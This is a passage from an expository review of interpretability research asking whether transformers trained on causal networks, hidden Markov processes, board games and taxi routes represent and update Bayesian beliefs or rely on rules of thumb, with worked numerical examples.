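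The network then combines information through attention, which gives each position a weighted sum of information from itself and earlier positions. Only one of each network's two attention layers is useful, the first in 31 networks and the second in 14. Mohammadpour and Franke established this by copying a layer's output from one run into another and measuring how much the prediction changed. The weights in the useful layer depend only on position, so they are the same for causes and effects, and for plus and minus. After two symbols of a group, the result is close to an average. Each symbol contributes between 0.54 and 0.57 of what it would contribute alone, where a sum would give 1 and an exact average 0.5.

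Two plus effects therefore produce the same value part as one, while a plus and a minus cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke call this direction in the residual stream a belief coordinate. When only effects have appeared, it has only three readings, for plus, minus and no preference. It gives the sign of the evidence but not the amount, so posteriors of 80 per cent and 94.1 per cent produce the same reading.

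The amount comes from LayerNorm, the last operation before the output weights. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the 16 numbers from each of them, divides the results by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It was originally meant to stabilise training, as Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. In these networks, its scaling also depends on the number of effects, because the 16 numbers vary less after two than after one.

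The states vary less because averaging shrinks the parts that identify the variables. Measured from their common centre, these parts for the cause and the two effects add up to zero, so the average of any two points directly away from the third and is half as long as the third. This lets the network predict which variable comes next, but it also makes the whole state smaller. When two effects agree, averaging does not shrink the part that encodes their value, so dividing by the smaller standard deviation makes the belief stronger.

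A simplified example shows how close this can come to the right answer. Suppose each variable part has length 1, and each value part has length 0.1 and is at right angles to the variable parts.

| Effects so far | Variable part | Value part | Overall length | Value part ÷ overall length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one plus | 1 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.0995 |
| two plus | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.510 | 0.196 |
| one plus, one minus | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

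LayerNorm divides by the overall length, apart from a constant factor. If the output weights turn 0.0995 into log odds of 1.386, the correct value for one effect, they turn 0.196 into 2.73, a probability of 93.9 per cent. The exact answer is 94.1 per cent. In the real networks, LayerNorm accounts for most of the increase between one effect and two, and the shrinking variable parts account for most of the change in scale.

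### Addition by averaging and rescaling

The network averages the evidence, whereas Bayes' rule adds it. LayerNorm then makes up the difference by dividing by a standard deviation, which works because a sum is an average multiplied by the number of items. Someone looking for Bayes' rule in these networks would probably look for a quantity that rises by 1.386 with each plus effect, but the residual stream after attention contains no such quantity. The role of LayerNorm would also be easy to miss because, as Baroni and colleagues point out, people who study the insides of transformers often treat it as a fixed scaling to simplify the analysis.

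The mechanism fits Duleba's description of something that does not look Bayesian at first glance but has a close Bayesian translation. However, it is specialised for this task. With three effects and four equally spaced variable parts, the average of two parts would be about 0.58 times as long as a single part, so two agreeing effects would count for about 1.73 times as much as one, instead of twice as much. A network would need a different arrangement to get that case right. Mohammadpour and Franke trained no networks on more than two effects.

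Larger language models also use LayerNorm to adjust their confidence. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined models with up to 7 billion parameters and found neurons that lengthen the residual stream in directions with almost no direct effect on the output. LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which makes the prediction less confident but rarely changes which token is most likely. But when Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from every size of GPT-2 and trained the models a little further, the confidence neurons no longer had any effect, and performance fell only slightly. Neither study shows that language models use LayerNorm to count evidence.

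### Changing the belief

A probe could find the belief coordinate even if the network didn't use it, so Mohammadpour and Franke apply a stricter standard called causal abstraction. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if every intervention on the model corresponds to an intervention on the network with the same result.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum in a particular place. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6, copies the state of that place, and inserts it while the network is processing 1, 2 and 3. If the hypothesis is right, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The paper also applies the test to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another.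 The network that was 88 per cent accurate partly matched a logical model of the task, while the one that was 46 per cent accurate did not match it at all.

In the Bayesian model of the symbols, the belief about the cause determines the prediction for an effect that has not yet appeared. In the 0.8 context, the relation is

P(effect is plus) = 0.8 × P(cause is plus) + 0.2 × P(cause is minus)

Suppose one plus effect has appeared, so the cause is plus with probability 80 per cent and the other effect is plus with probability 68 per cent. If an experimenter strengthens the belief that the cause is plus by one unit of evidence, these probabilities should rise to 94.1 and 76.5 per cent. If the experimenter weakens it by one unit, both should fall to 50 per cent.

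Mohammadpour and Franke made such changes by adding to the belief coordinate just after the working attention layer. Adding one unit changed the log odds of the cause by slightly less than the correct amount. The prediction for the other effect changed along with the log odds as the formula requires across the range of changes they tried, most accurately in the 0.9 context. The cause and the other effect have different symbols with separate output weights, so a direction that influenced only the prediction of the cause would have failed this test. After two effects, the same addition changed the log odds of the cause more, by a ratio close to the one they had calculated from LayerNorm.

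Mohammadpour and Franke describe the log odds of both the cause and the other effect as proportional to the belief coordinate. If so, the agreement cannot hold for changes of every size. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of the other effect cannot exceed 80 per cent in the 0.8 context, even when the cause is certain. But if its log odds are proportional to the coordinate, a large enough change in the coordinate would push the probability above that limit.

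Adding to a network's activations also differs from copying them from another run, because it can create states that no input would produce, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) warn in *Causal Abstraction*. Success with such a state shows that a researcher can control the network, but not how the network reaches its answers. After one plus effect, strengthening the belief creates such a state, because the coordinate normally goes no higher. Weakening the belief by two units is less artificial, because the result should resemble the state the network reaches when that effect is minus instead.

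Causal abstraction is also only as strict as the mapping between network and model. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any non-linear function, every network matches every algorithm under mild assumptions. They also found a perfect match between a language-processing algorithm and language models with random weights. Interpretation maps have the same problem of too much freedom. Mohammadpour and Franke allow much less freedom, because their belief coordinate is a single straight direction with a fixed unit.

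Even a restricted mapping allows more than one description. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a circuit can have several faithful interpretations at different levels of detail, including the circuit itself. Here, "average the values and multiply by the count" describes the same behaviour as "apply Bayes' rule", and the experiment doesn't favour either description.

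### Where the match weakens

In the withheld context, the networks give the correct log odds after one effect, but less than double that value after two agreeing effects. Mohammadpour and Franke traced this to LayerNorm. Between one effect and two, the variance of the residual stream falls only 67 per cent as much as it does in the other contexts, so LayerNorm strengthens the belief less. In the simplified example above, a shortfall of this size would make the log odds after two effects 1.41 times those after one, and the probability of a plus cause 87.6 per cent instead of 93.9. They found that the shortfall came from many small misalignments between the network's components rather than a single fault.

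A program that stored the reliability of an effect and applied Bayes' rule would not make this error, because once it had the right answer for one effect, it could double the log odds for two without further training. The networks carry most of the method over from the other contexts, so they cannot have memorised a separate answer for each pair of symbols. But the method depends on a geometric arrangement that is less exact where training gave no feedback.

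Averaging over all the contexts would have hidden much of this error. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) recommends dividing a network's inputs into those for which an interpretation works and those for which it fails, to find out what distinguishes the two groups. Separating the withheld context from the others serves the same purpose here.

### The three tests

The networks' answers match the Bayesian model's in the cases covered in training and come close in the withheld ones. Mohammadpour and Franke used the Bayesian model to generate the data, so they could not have adjusted the model afterwards to fit the networks' answers.

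The state match depends on how much of the network's state the interpretation map uses. A map that uses only the belief coordinate fails, because the same reading has to represent posteriors of both 80 and 94.1 per cent. A map that also uses the variable parts can distinguish one effect from two and assign approximately the right posterior to each. These posteriors change from one symbol to the next as Bayes' rule requires, apart from the shortfall in the withheld context. However, the network computes the second posterior by averaging information from both symbols afresh, whereas the counting machines calculate it from the first posterior.

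The evidence for separable parts is weaker. Mohammadpour and Franke located and changed the belief about the cause, but that belief is a result of inference, not one of the probabilities in the model. The reliability of an effect influences both the distance between its plus and minus embeddings and how strongly the output responds to the belief coordinate. Mohammadpour and Franke did not try changing a reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 while leaving everything else alone.

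The experiment cannot show where a network would store its prior, because the prior odds are always even and add zero to the log odds. If an uneven prior were part of the belief coordinate, LayerNorm would wrongly double it along with the evidence. LayerNorm's learned shift would be a better place for the prior, since the shift is applied after the division. Training networks on causes with uneven prior odds would show whether they store the prior there.

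### The direction of the arrows

No amount of this training data is enough to determine which way the arrows point. Suppose the graph were a chain, in which the first effect caused the middle variable and the middle variable caused the second effect. If the first variable in the chain is plus half the time, and each later variable agrees with the one before it with probability 0.8, all three are plus with probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32. The common-cause model gives the same probability, and the two models also agree on the other seven combinations.

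Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed that two graphs are equivalent exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders. A collider here is a variable with arrows into it from two others that are not linked to each other. The common cause and the chains in either direction have the same links and no colliders, so they are equivalent. In all of them, the two outer variables are related, but become independent once the middle one is known.

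The alarm network has a collider, the alarm itself, so burglary and earthquake are independent until the alarm's state is known. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* that no chain or common cause can produce this pattern. The symbol data rule out a collider because the two effects agree 68 per cent of the time in the 0.8 context, whereas independent variables with even odds would agree only half the time.

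The networks' embeddings of the cause differ from those of the effects. But in the data, the cause is distinguished only by being the middle variable, which agrees with each of the others 80 per cent of the time in the 0.8 context, and it would also be the middle variable in a chain. Mohammadpour and Franke accept that their setup cannot recover its precise causal role. Intervening on the process that generates the symbols could help tell the two structures apart. If an experimenter forced the first effect to be plus, the middle variable would still be plus with probability 50 per cent in the common-cause model, but with probability 80 per cent in a chain that starts from that effect. The training sequences contain no such interventions.

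## Transformers trained on hidden Markov processes

In Mohammadpour and Franke's task, the hidden cause keeps the same value for a whole group of symbols. But many things an agent has to track, such as the weather or the position of an animal behind cover, change as the observations come in. The simplest model of a changing hidden cause is a hidden Markov process. Its hidden state changes at random from step to step, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. At each step, the process emits a visible symbol that depends on the hidden state. As a Bayesian network, it is a chain of hidden variables, each with an arrow to the next one and an arrow to its own symbol. The same two probability tables apply at every step, one for the changes of state and one for the symbols.

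### One update by hand

Suppose there are two hidden states, left and right. The state persists from one step to the next with probability 0.9, and the symbol (L or R) names the current state correctly with probability 0.8. An observer starts with even odds and sees R, which raises the probability of right to 0.80. Before the next symbol arrives, the state may have switched, so the probability falls to

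0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

A second R raises the probability again, to 0.592 ÷ (0.592 + 0.052) = 0.92. If the state could not change, two R's would have raised it to 0.94. The belief state is the observer's set of probabilities at a given moment, and it contains all the information in the past symbols about future ones.

For the general formula, write the belief state as a row of probabilities η. Each symbol *x* has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*. The new belief state is

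η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ ÷ (sum of the entries of η T⁽ˣ⁾)

With right listed before left, the matrix for R has rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying the starting belief (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.37, 0.13). The sum of these two numbers, 0.5, is the probability of seeing R, and dividing by it gives the new belief (0.74, 0.26). The formula accounts for both the evidence and the passage of time.

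### A fractal in the residual stream

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would represent these belief states. Their main example, a process called Mess3, has three hidden states. Each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own symbol 85 per cent of the time.

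A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The corners stand for certainty and the centre for complete uncertainty. Each symbol moves the point towards one corner, by an amount that depends on where the point was. It therefore shrinks and distorts the whole set of possible beliefs into a smaller copy near that corner. Mess3 has three symbols, so its belief states form a fractal made up of three such copies, each made up of three smaller ones, and so on.

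The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers at each position, and it took up to ten symbols as input. Shai and colleagues ran it on every possible input, calculated the exact belief state for each, and fitted a linear probe to predict the belief state's three probabilities from the 64 numbers. The probe's output reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of 0.02.

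A probe with enough free parameters can find almost any pattern in 64 dimensions, so they ran several controls. They fitted the probe to 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the other 80 per cent, and the error hardly changed. They also shuffled the belief states among the inputs, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection with the symbols. The probe then mapped every point to the centre of the triangle. They also applied the analysis to earlier stages of training and found that the fractal emerged gradually as the network's predictions improved.

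### What finding it linearly adds

The presence of this information is unsurprising. A theorem by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield implies that a recurrent network, which carries a single state forward, can predict the next symbol as well as possible only if that state retains everything the past reveals about the entire future. Two histories that give the same odds for the next symbol may give different odds for later ones, and a network that had merged them into one state could not distinguish them later. The argument is less direct for a transformer, which can access earlier positions, but its input trivially contains the same information.

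The linear form is a separate finding, because a transformer can predict well without it. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with weights chosen by hand by Rick Goldstein that solves one of their tasks perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. A linear code is still useful to the network because each layer takes weighted sums of the residual stream, so later layers can use a linearly encoded belief directly.

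For Mess3, however, the probe may have found something less interesting than a belief. The matrices imply that

P(next symbol is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × P(current state is A)

and the same holds for the other two symbols. The next-symbol probabilities therefore form the same fractal on a smaller scale, and a network that represented only its next prediction could look as if it represented hidden states.

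Shai and colleagues addressed this with a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer who knows where the cycle starts gives even odds on the second bit regardless of the first, but has to remember the first bit to predict the third. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol predictions. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between exact belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but poorly matched the distances between next-symbol predictions (0.31). The network therefore kept information beyond what was required to predict the next symbol. However, the full pattern appeared only when the probe read all the layers together, which also gave the probe several times as many numbers to work with.

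None of this shows how the network updates the belief states, or that it uses them. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for an updating circuit.

### Updating in parallel

Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one, but an attention layer processes all the past symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out what such a layer can compute instead. They trained transformers with a single attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that acts on each position separately.

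In their account, attention starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states and adds an independent correction for each symbol. The correction is the difference that the symbol would make if it were the only one the observer had seen:

constrained belief = long-run probabilities + sum of (belief given one symbol alone − long-run probabilities)

In the left-right example, the long-run probability of right is 0.5. An R at the current step raises the probability to 0.80, a correction of 0.30. An R one step ago raises it to 0.74, a correction of 0.24, and an R two steps ago gives a correction of 0.192. Each step back multiplies the correction by 0.8.

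| Symbols, oldest first | Full Bayesian update | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| L, R | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| R, R | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| R, R, R | 0.95 | 1.23 |

The constrained belief matches the exact posterior for one symbol and nearly matches it when the symbols conflict. When the symbols agree, the constrained belief is too high and can exceed one, because each symbol's correction is computed independently of the others. The MLP has to convert these sums of corrections into proper posteriors.

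Piotrowski and colleagues found this in networks trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the residual stream contained a fractal that differed from the belief states and resembled the one predicted by the formula. After the MLP, it contained the fractal of exact belief states. The fractal after attention matched the prediction most closely when a state emitted its own symbol with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6, and less closely outside that range. This resembles the common-cause networks, where attention averages the evidence and LayerNorm corrects the amount.

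The theory also predicted how many attention heads a network would need. (A head is a unit within an attention layer with its own weights over past positions.) If *x* is the probability of moving from one state to each of the other two, each step back should multiply a symbol's influence by 1 − 3*x*, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix. This factor is negative when *x* is more than one third. At *x* = 0.5, for example, the state always changes, so a symbol is evidence against its associated state one step later and evidence for that state two steps later. A single head cannot reproduce this alternation because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head did badly on such processes. Networks with two heads succeeded by using one head for odd distances and the other for even distances, with opposite effects.

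These results partly locate the transition probabilities in a network that has no table of them. With *x* = 0.15, attention to past symbols was multiplied by about 0.55 with each step back, as the theory predicts, and hardly depended on which symbols they were. A researcher could recover *x* from that factor as (1 − 0.55) ÷ 3. The evidence carried by each symbol is in the vectors that attention adds up, which point towards the three corners of the triangle. But the transition probabilities also affect the lengths of those vectors and the bending that the MLP has to do, and Piotrowski and colleagues have no formula for the bending.

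### Separate beliefs about separate parts

The networks described so far could hold a probability for every hidden state. A realistic process, like the full list of possible worlds, has far too many states for that. If the parts of the process are independent given the observations, a network can instead keep a separate belief about each part, which takes fewer numbers. For two copies of the left-right process, a full belief covers four combinations and needs three numbers, since the four probabilities sum to 1. If the copies are independent given the observations, two numbers are enough, the probability of right in each copy. For example, if those probabilities are 0.74 and 0.92, the probability that both are right is 0.74 × 0.92 ≈ 0.68.

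Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers learn a separate belief about each hidden process or one joint belief about all of them. They ran five hidden processes, or factors, side by side. Three were versions of Mess3 with three symbols each, and two were processes called Bloch Walks with four symbols each. The network received only a code number for each of the 432 combinations of symbols, so its input didn't indicate that there were five factors. A belief about each factor varies in two dimensions, so five separate beliefs need 10 dimensions, while a joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

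The networks learned a separate belief about each factor. At the start of training, about 100 directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the residual stream. By the end, 11 were enough, compared with a prediction of 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for joint ones. The main networks had only 120 numbers at each position, too few to hold the full joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about all five factors. When Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one factor and held the other four fixed, the activations moved mainly within a two-dimensional subspace, nearly at right angles to those of the other factors. The embeddings of the 432 code numbers were also arranged according to the five hidden symbols.

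An observer can hold separate beliefs about factors even when the factors influence each other. In a second experiment, each factor's behaviour depended on symbols from the factors before it in a chain. Each code number reveals all five symbols, so the observer knows what influence each factor has received, and the beliefs about them stay independent. The networks again used about 10 dimensions.

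The Bloch Walks complicate translating a network back into probabilities over hidden states, because no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can generate them. Three numbers are still enough to summarize everything in the past observations that helps predict future ones. The networks represented these numbers too, but the numbers are not the probabilities of any finite set of hidden states.

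### When the parts are not independent

In a third experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some of the code numbers with random ones. This links the factors, because a random code number is misleading about all five at once. As a smaller example, suppose there are two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a report on each that is right 80 per cent of the time. Half the time, a random pair replaces both reports. If the observer sees (1, 1), the exact probabilities are as follows.

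| Hidden bits | Exact joint belief | Product of separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.445 | 0.4225 |
| 1, 0 | 0.205 | 0.2275 |
| 0, 1 | 0.205 | 0.2275 |
| 0, 0 | 0.145 | 0.1225 |

Each bit has a 0.65 probability of being 1. If the observer learns that the first bit is 1, the reports look more likely to be genuine, and the probability that the second bit is 1 should rise to 0.68. An observer with separate beliefs about each bit would leave it at 0.65.

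At every noise level, the networks were using about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that number when the noise was slight, but when it was heavy they gradually used more dimensions and predicted better. Under heavy noise, then, they had first represented the factors as independent even though this made their predictions less accurate. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring. Simple recurrent networks and LSTMs, a more elaborate recurrent design, showed this bias less clearly.

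The preference amounts to a built-in approximation, because separate beliefs cannot represent a correlation between the factors, whatever evidence arrives. Of all the beliefs that treat the factors as independent, the product of the exact separate beliefs is the closest to the exact joint belief, as measured by relative entropy. Duleba describes heuristics as layered on top of a model, but this approximation is part of the model's form. Researchers can therefore predict the resulting departures from Bayes' rule in advance, which answers the worry that a defender of the claim could excuse any mismatch as a heuristic. In the example, an observer with separate beliefs would assign the correct probability to each bit but underestimate the probability that both are 1 by 0.0225.

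Part of the preference for separate beliefs may come from the transformer's output layer, which they suit much better than a joint belief does. This layer computes the logarithms of the predicted probabilities, up to a constant, as weighted sums of the residual stream. For independent factors, the probability of a code number is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Twelve directions are enough to express these logarithms for every code number, two for each factor with three symbols and three for each factor with four. The dimension counts measure variance, so they could miss a correlation that matters for prediction but lies in the remaining 5 per cent.

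### Agents that influence each other

*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to loops in which two agents respond to each other's actions. It proved that an observer who sees all the actions and starts with independent beliefs about the two agents can keep those beliefs separate without losing information. In transformers trained on such sequences, linear probes recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992.

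They also tested whether the networks used these beliefs. They took the belief about one agent from a different sequence, inserted it into that agent's part of the residual stream, and left the other agent's part unchanged. The network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to the Bayesian answer for the new combination of beliefs. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. The method did not work for every process they tried.

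The number of dimensions saved by keeping separate beliefs grows quickly with the number of agents. In one experiment, agents passed messages around a ring, as in the game of telephone. With five agents, the joint belief has 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, while the separate beliefs have 40 in total. With three to five agents, the networks used as many directions as separate beliefs require, to within one.

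Hiding one agent's actions removes the advantage, so an observer who sees less can need a larger model. Any guess about that agent's state then implies a guess about what it did, and so about how the other agent has responded. In Ehrlich and colleagues' test process, hiding the actions increased the exact belief from 8 dimensions to about 22. The networks used 16 directions on average when the actions were visible and 27 when they were hidden, with an increase in all ten comparisons.

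### Bayesian wind tunnels

Each of these networks learned a single process, so training could build that process's probabilities into the weights. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra ruled this out in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*. They used tasks they call Bayesian wind tunnels, in which the exact posterior is known and there are too many possible problems for a network to memorise the answers. In one task, every sequence comes from a new hidden Markov process with five states and five symbols. The sequence starts with a header that gives the transition and symbol probabilities, and the network has to apply them to the symbols that follow.

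They compared the uncertainty of the network's answers with that of the exact answers, measured in bits (a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty). They reported that their transformers were accurate to between 0.001 and 0.0001 bits. On sequences of the training length, 20 steps, a transformer with 2.7 million parameters was off by 0.000075 bits on average. At 50 steps the error was still small, at 0.029 bits, and it grew smoothly with no jump at step 20. This suggests the network had learned a repeatable procedure. But in another comparison, a transformer of similar size was off by 0.049 bits at the training length, so training does not always produce such precision.

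A network could have the right level of uncertainty but be 90 per cent sure of the wrong state, so Agarwal, Dalal and Misra also compared the full distributions. They report an average relative entropy of 0.00011 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and an average total variation distance of 0.018. These figures cannot both be right, because a relative entropy that small means the distance can be at most 0.0074, but either figure would indicate a close match.

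The match depends on whether the network can extract the evidence. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) gave transformers pairs of numbers from 0 to 15 produced by an unknown rule. The rule was equally likely to be a rotation, which adds a fixed amount and wraps round after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one mapping. If the rule is a rotation, the first pair determines the amount. If the second pair fits the same rotation, the odds on a rotation become 15 to 1, because an arbitrary mapping could have paired the second input with any of the 15 remaining outputs.

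In experiments by Dalal and colleagues, a transformer given ordinary number tokens came within 0.12 bits of the exact answer. The error rose to 1.28 bits when the numbers had new names in every sequence, with a header listing their order, even though the Bayesian calculation was the same. Networks with up to 316 million parameters also failed on this version. When the new names stayed the same throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits. The networks also handled changing names well when they could recognise the rule by matching symbols, without arithmetic. They seem to weigh evidence accurately once they recognise it, but recognising it is a separate skill that they may lack.

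### Which parts can be changed

The behavioural match is close, and the researchers chose the generating processes before training. The evidence for a state match is also good, because one fixed linear map takes the networks' states to approximately correct posteriors after each new symbol. Where the networks factor the joint belief, the map gives separate beliefs instead. But as in the common-cause networks, attention goes back to the symbols each time rather than starting from the last belief. Keenan Pepper, whose work Shai and colleagues cite, found the same geometry in recurrent networks, which do carry a state forward.

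The evidence on the third test, separable parts, is mixed. Ehrlich and colleagues could change the belief about one agent without disturbing the belief about the other, but that belief, like Mohammadpour and Franke's belief coordinate, is not one of the model's own probabilities. Piotrowski and colleagues showed where attention reflects the transition and symbol probabilities, but did not change one of these probabilities in a trained network. Making attention fade more slowly, for example, might not produce the beliefs appropriate to a more persistent state, because the MLP would still be correcting for the old process.

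In the wind tunnel, anyone can change a single transition probability by editing the header. The model in the header passes the third test because it is written explicitly in the input. The weights contain a general procedure for using such models.

### A search without a known answer

No one can specify the hidden process that generates ordinary English, so there are no exact belief states for a probe of a language model to predict. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead searched Gemma-2-9B, Google's 9-billion-parameter language model, for the geometric shapes that belief states would form. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. Levinson grouped 16,384 of these features into clusters and looked for clusters whose activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent.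 In an earlier test on a synthetic process with five known factors, the method recovered all five, but only roughly (an average R² of 0.61).

The search produced 13 candidates. A triangle can also appear when several features cover different kinds of text, so Levinson checked whether the position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature did. Five candidates passed in at least one of two sets of samples, and none of three randomly assembled clusters did. Only one of the five responded to steering, in which Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner and another model judged whether the text changed accordingly. Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person. The cluster scored 0.419, not far above the 0.358 of the best random cluster, and its predictive advantage disappeared in the interior of the triangle,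 where a real mixture of beliefs should matter most. The two clusters that passed in both sets of samples were not tested by steering because their corners were too hard to label.

Levinson calls this preliminary evidence. Even with a clear triangle, we could not check whether a point inside it represented the right probabilities without specifying a model of what the text depends on.

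## Board games, taxi routes and planetary orbits: world model or rules of thumb

Researchers can avoid Levinson's difficulty by training networks on worlds whose rules the researchers fully know, such as a board game or a street map. These worlds have far more states than the hidden Markov processes of the last section, but they are deterministic, so the moves so far determine the position exactly. A Bayesian observer who knew the rules would always give one state a probability of 1. The experiments below therefore test whether a network has learned the right states and transitions between them, but reveal little about its probabilities.

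### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, yet its top prediction is an illegal move only about once in 10,000 predictions.

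Li's team fitted probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activations. Linear probes had an error rate of more than 20 per cent, compared with 1.7 to 4.6 per cent in the deeper layers for probes that were themselves small neural networks, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025). When Li's team changed the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

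*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explained why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels were more than 99 per cent accurate from the fourth layer onwards.

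A high score can still mislead, because a disc never leaves its square. The list of moves shows which squares are occupied and who played there, so only the changes of colour need working out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes measuring a probe against a floor, the score that simple inputs allow, and a ceiling, the score that the full input allows:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

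If a guess that ignored changes of colour scored 0.6 and the ceiling was 1, a probe that scored 0.9 would recover 75 per cent of the headroom between them. Garg rechecked four influential probing studies, including work on Othello, against a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the input text largely explained others.

### Many narrow rules

A person would work out the board by replaying the game one move at a time. Othello-GPT cannot do this, because it has eight layers and games last up to 60 moves. It also cannot start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in the later layers, whose output the early layers cannot use when they process the next move.

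*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on LessWrong in 2024, suggests that the network applies many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, and adds up the results. For example, when the opponent has just played A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, one rule shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule doesn't check who owns the discs on B4 and C4, so it sometimes fires wrongly, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The probe's reading of a square therefore goes up and down from layer to layer.

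Other neurons detect legal moves. Any of 1,036 patterns of discs in a line can make a move in Othello legal. In layers 4 to 6, the researchers found neurons that respond almost exclusively to patterns that make one particular move legal, and these neurons covered 75 per cent of the patterns. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a single short algorithm, but their best guess was that it has only rules of thumb.

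Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. Trees no more than four questions deep described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. To check that these neurons affected the network's predictions, the team switched off those that detect when a particular line makes a move legal. For squares outside the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of positions. When a different line made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.8 per cent. The neurons therefore act as the trees describe, but in most positions something else in the network keeps the move's probability above that threshold. Singh and colleagues also point to circuits, found by another researcher, that carry changes of ownership from move to move and do not follow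 short rules.

### Right on ordinary boards, wrong on a rare one

A small invented example shows how such rules can combine. Suppose that the opponent has just played A4 and that the disc on B4 was mine. It becomes theirs only if an unbroken line of my discs, starting at B4, ends at one of their discs. A network might decide this with a score, where a positive total means "theirs":

- Start at −1.
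- Add 2 if C4 is occupied.
- Subtract 2 if C4 is mine and D4 is empty.

| C4 | D4 | E4 | Score | Answer from the rules | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | any | any | −1 | mine | mine |
| theirs | any | any | 1 | theirs | theirs |
| mine | theirs | any | 1 | theirs | theirs |
| mine | empty | any | −1 | mine | mine |
| mine | mine | theirs | 1 | theirs | theirs |
| mine | mine | empty | 1 | theirs | mine |

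Adding 2 whenever C4 is occupied is too generous. The subtraction corrects this in the fourth row but not in the last, where three of my discs stand in a line with no opposing disc at the end, and the rules turn B4 over anyway. (The opponent's move can still be legal if it traps discs in another direction.) If such positions are rare in the training games, the mistake adds little to the network's overall error.

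Five more subtractions, one for each longer line that is left open, would make the score correct for every arrangement of the row, so the rules would give the same answers as the official rule for this square. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that a long list of local checks may be a simple algorithm run in parallel, if a short description generates the whole list. The subtractions in the example meet that condition because they all follow one template.

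### Different routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi rides across a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each ride consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from routes that were shortest after random changes to the distances, and a third from random walks. Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal. The first network found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

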